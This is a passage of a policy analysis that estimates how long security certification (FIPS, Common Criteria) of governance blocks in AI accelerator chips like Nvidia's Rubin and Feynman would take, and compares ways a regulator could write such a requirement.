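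Feynman is the riskiest step in this plan. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia will stack Feynman's dies, which would change where an attacker could place a probe or aim a laser, so evaluators could reuse little of their physical testing from Rubin. If they found a weakness that needed new silicon, another nine months of work would push the certificate to April 2029, and 29% of units would be sold by then.

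A FIPS validation that started on the same day would finish between December 2027 and September 2028. If it finished near September 2028, the maker could not submit Feynman as a port of an already validated block until the chip was shipping. Anyone writing a rule that requires both certificates should therefore treat FIPS as more likely to cause a delay.

The launch dates could also move. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributed the delay to problems with a circuit board, citing the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia answered that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rack, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). A late rack need not delay the chip, which might ship in the current rack. If Rubin Ultra did slip by six months, its certificate would be only one month late,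 provided that Nvidia did not change the security hardware in the meantime.

### If the FIPS queue returns to its 2025 length

NIST had 181 modules on its list on 30 November 2026. In autumn 2025, when Lawlor put the queue at 13 to 15 months, the list had 236 modules, only 30% more, so the number of modules does not explain the wait. A 14-month wait for that many modules implies about 17 certificates a month, compared with about 44 a month in the first half of 2026.

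Today's list of 181 modules would take 14 months to clear if output fell to about 13 a month. At the current output of 44 a month, the list would have to grow to about 600 modules to take that long. Losing reviewers or ending the quicker "focused" reviews is therefore a more likely cause of a new backlog than a rush of applications. A government shutdown can also delay reviews, because a review cannot start until NIST has the fee. Lawlor noted that during the October 2025 shutdown, the CMVP's reviewers counted as essential staff but the people who process its fees did not.

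If the 2025 queue returned, the whole-chip and new-block plans would take roughly ten months longer. The reused-block plan would avoid this delay if the CMVP kept handling ports separately from new modules. If ports had to join the main queue, the certificate would come about 13 months after shipment. A government that wants makers to reuse blocks should therefore ask the CMVP to keep a separate queue for ports.

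### If ten makers apply at once

Ten more applicants would hardly affect the CMVP. If each submitted three modules, the 30 reports would equal about three weeks of its output. The CMVP has about 15 staff and issues 44 certificates a month, or roughly three per person. At that rate, the extra reports would take ten person-months, or 20 if half of the current certificates were quick cases. One or two more reviewers for a year would be enough.

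FIPS laboratories also have room. Lawlor counted 23 of them, with 243 modules under test, so ten more would add about 4%.

Skilled hardware attackers are scarcer. Evaluating a block at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of attack testing, costs $900,000 in the middle estimate. At $1,400 per evaluator per day, close to the rate assumed for the French scheme, this pays for about 640 days of work. Ten evaluations over nine months would need about 43 full-time evaluators, or 24 to 62 across the range of cost estimates. The certification bodies would need about two more certifiers, since each review takes about eight weeks.

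New laboratories could not fill a gap quickly. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe a Polish laboratory that opened in 2019 and gained accreditation in 2021. When they wrote, it had completed an evaluation of software's resistance to very capable attackers but was still preparing to prove its ability to test hardware. One of its software attacks took more than a month and needed several experts. In Germany, individual evaluators must also pass a competency assessment and complete a government workshop, according to BSI's *Competency assessment for CC (Common Criteria) evaluators and Common Criteria Workshop*.

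This is indirect evidence of a shortage, because it shows that capacity grows slowly, not that existing laboratories are full. Established smart-card laboratories may have spare teams, so a government should ask them before it sets a date.

The effect of a shortage is easier to estimate. If the laboratories can spare 17 experienced people, they can run four new-block evaluations at a time. The first four makers start immediately, the next four wait nine months, and the last two wait 18 months. If the makers reuse blocks instead, each evaluation occupies a similar team for only seven weeks, so the last two makers wait 14 weeks. The table is for a chip that is sold for two years and works for five.

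| Situation | Whole chip | New block | Reused block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 20 months late | 9 months late | 2.5 months early |
| Units / working time uncertified | 83% / 14% | 38% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| FIPS queue as in 2025 | 30 months late | 20 months late | 13 months late if ports join the main queue |
| Units / working time uncertified | 100% / 30% | 83% / 14% | 54% / 6% |
| Ten makers at once | About 20 months late | 9, 18 or 27 months late | 11 weeks early to 3 weeks late |
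| Units / working time uncertified | 83% / 14% | 38–100% / 3–25% | 0–3% / below 0.1% |

The whole-chip plan barely changes with ten applicants because it uses only FIPS, which has more laboratories but tests resistance to physical attacks much less. The first year of a rule would be the hardest for the other two plans. If ten makers later brought reused blocks to the laboratories at different times of year, about seven evaluators could do all the attack testing.

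### Cost against delay

A $1 million certification adds $1 to the cost of each chip if the maker sells one million of them. A start-up that sells 10,000 would pay $100 per chip.

Delay costs far more. Vera Rubin's first-quarter sales average about $6.7 billion a month. If Rubin earns Nvidia's average gross margin, reported as 74.8%, losing a month of sales would cost about $5 billion in gross profit. A delay that stopped all of Nvidia's data-centre sales would hold up about $36 billion in revenue a month.

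However, not all of the delayed revenue would be lost, because some customers would wait and others would buy Blackwell instead. If every customer waited a month and then paid in full, the delay to $6.7 billion would cost about $56 million, assuming money is worth 10% a year. Even this low estimate is 56 times the cost of the certificate. Stopping production would also be difficult. According to Kerravala, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's supply agreements run through the end of the decade.

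A large maker therefore has good reason to pay for extra evaluators, early test samples and a second attempt at its documents. Makers could also pay for evaluation capacity before a rule takes effect. At the daily rate above, 43 evaluators would cost about $12 million a year in total, much less than a one-month delay to one Nvidia product would cost.

By the same figures, each month of further testing could cost the maker at least 50 times the laboratory's whole fee if sales depend on the certificate. Because the maker chooses and pays the laboratory, this would put pressure on the laboratory to stop looking for faults. A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning laboratories to makers, or by having a second team repeat a sample of the attacks.

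### Ways to write the rule

**Banning sales before certification** is the only form of the requirement that keeps every uncertified chip off the market, and it gives makers the strongest motive to start early. But it would also make chip sales depend on the staffing of a government office. If the FIPS queue returned to its 2025 length, a maker that had done everything on time could still lose more than a year of sales, and the government would probably have to grant exemptions. The ban would also favour makers that already have a certified block.

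The US rule requiring agencies to buy from NIAP's list for national security systems comes closest to this form. But it restricts only the buyer, so a maker without a certificate can still sell to everyone else. An export ban would not leave the maker those other buyers, so the purchasing rule is weak evidence that a sales ban would work.

A **grace period** would let makers sell a chip for a fixed time before it needed a certificate. Nine months would suit the new-block plan and leave only 3% of working time uncertified. But if each product received 12 months, a maker on a yearly release cycle could sell a refresh for a year, replace it and never certify anything. The period should therefore run from the first shipment of a security block, and a new product name should not restart it.

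A single date for the whole industry would also create a late rush of submissions to hardware evaluators. The end of FIPS 140-2 probably caused a similar rush, even though makers had five years' notice. Separate dates for each maker's next product would spread the work.

Under **provisional approval with a duty to update or recall**, a maker could ship after a lighter review and finish the certification later. The CMVP's interim certificates, which Corsec linked to public concern about delays, are a precedent. This approach catches basic design mistakes before any chip leaves the factory, and it does not penalize a maker when the certifying office is slow.

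Provisional approval is weak because some failures cannot be fixed after the chips are sold. A maker can correct firmware remotely, but it cannot repair silicon in a foreign data centre, and a smuggler will not return a recalled chip. Provisional approval is therefore safer for sales to known operators in trusted countries than for exports with a high risk of diversion. A deposit that the maker loses if it misses the final deadline would make the duty more credible.

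A rule that requires certification of only the security block lets makers reuse most of the work, which is the main reason they can get a certificate before launch. Such a rule suits a location check, but it can mislead when a governance function depends on circuits outside the block. For a usage meter, the rule should also require a test of the counters on every new architecture.

Data centre operators could be required to use certified chips after a set date. This would suit accelerators' long service life, because a chip bought without a certificate can gain one later. The duty would also fall on organisations that a regulator can find and inspect. Existing rules for cloud services place a similar duty on the companies that run the servers. According to Keyfactor, the US government enforces the use of validated cryptography partly through FedRAMP, its approval programme for cloud services.

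A duty on data centres does little against smuggling, since an operator with illegal chips is already hiding them. It also moves the risk of a failed evaluation from the maker to the buyer. If a chip were never certified, operators would have to switch off working equipment or persuade the government to move the date. The FIPS 140-2 deadline avoided this problem by letting agencies keep recently validated modules in existing systems while new purchases needed FIPS 140-3. A similar exception for chips would leave the uncertified ones running for years.

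Europe has a less strict precedent. ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) describes work to let an EUCC certificate serve as evidence that a product complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Makers could then choose between a certificate and another form of proof. This is easier for them, but governments that distrust one another may not accept the other form.

### A requirement that fits the release cycle

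The best rule would combine several of these forms, because a new block needs more time than a reused one. A workable version could say:

1. The certificate must cover the security block, its connection to the accelerator and every named governance function, with attack testing at AVA_VAN.5.
2. A chip with a new block may ship under provisional approval once the laboratory has accepted the security target and finished the design review. The maker must then keep the security hardware unchanged.
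3. The maker must obtain the full certificate within 12 months of the block's first shipment. Later products with the same block do not restart this period.
4. A chip with a reused block must have its certificate within one month of first shipment.
5. Data centres must stop using any chip that is still uncertified 18 months after its first shipment.
6. If the official queue grows beyond a published length, every deadline moves by the extra time.
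7. Operators may install emergency security patches immediately while the certifier reviews them.

A maker that used the full 12 months would leave half its units uncertified, but only 5% of their working time. If a regulator found this unacceptable for high-risk destinations, it could forbid exporting provisionally approved units there.

The rule should use an existing scheme. ENISA says an expert group needs 9 to 12 months to draft a new European scheme, and public comments and legislation come after that. EUCC began to apply in February 2025, almost six years after the law that made it possible. Even a new protection profile takes about two years. If work on one began in January 2027 and the 15-month evaluation followed, the first certificate would come in April 2030, about 19 months after Feynman's assumed launch. Extending an existing profile for security components would be faster.

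A rule that applies in several countries should also list the schemes it accepts. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec warn that EUCC certificates and those from national schemes outside Europe are not mutually recognized, and that about half of all Common Criteria certificates come from outside Europe. Without a list, a maker might have to pay for two evaluations by the same small group of specialists.

### Early signs of failure

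A regulator can spot most failing plans before the chip ships. The dates below are for a new block in Feynman, again assuming it ships in September 2028.

| When to check | Warning sign | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | No suitable protection profile or agreed security target | Up to two years if the maker needs a new profile |
| September 2027 | No signed laboratory contract, or no available hardware evaluators | A wait of nine months or more if many makers apply |
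| December 2027 | The security block's design is still changing | Evaluators have to repeat their document reviews |
| March 2028 | No finished silicon, or no test data for the random-number source | At least one month for each month of delay |
| During testing | New firmware inside the certified boundary | Repeated tests, or a certificate for an old version |
| At any time | The maker removes a governance function from the security target | A certificate that does not meet the rule |

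A firmware change that fixes a fault the laboratory found shows that the evaluation is working, but one that adds features is a bad sign, because it means the maker has not frozen the design. Lawlor advises makers to lock the versions of third-party code as well, since a supplier's update can force new tests.

The laboratory contract should give the maker the right to keep the test reports. Lawlor says this makes it easier to change laboratories and revalidate a product later. Without the reports, a maker whose laboratory ran out of staff might have to start again.

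NIST's public list helps in the last stage. A module that stays with its laboratory for more than 90 days, for correction or to answer comments, probably has a problem that a faster government review would not solve. On 30 November 2026, a Swissbit security key had been waiting for correction for a year.

A regulator should also watch the whole queue, because it can change quickly. According to sec-certs, it fell from 244 modules on 24 July 2026 to 217 on 10 August, a drop of 11% in 17 days. It could rise just as fast. A monthly check of how many modules are waiting for review, and how long they have waited, would give makers time to submit earlier or the government time to add reviewers.
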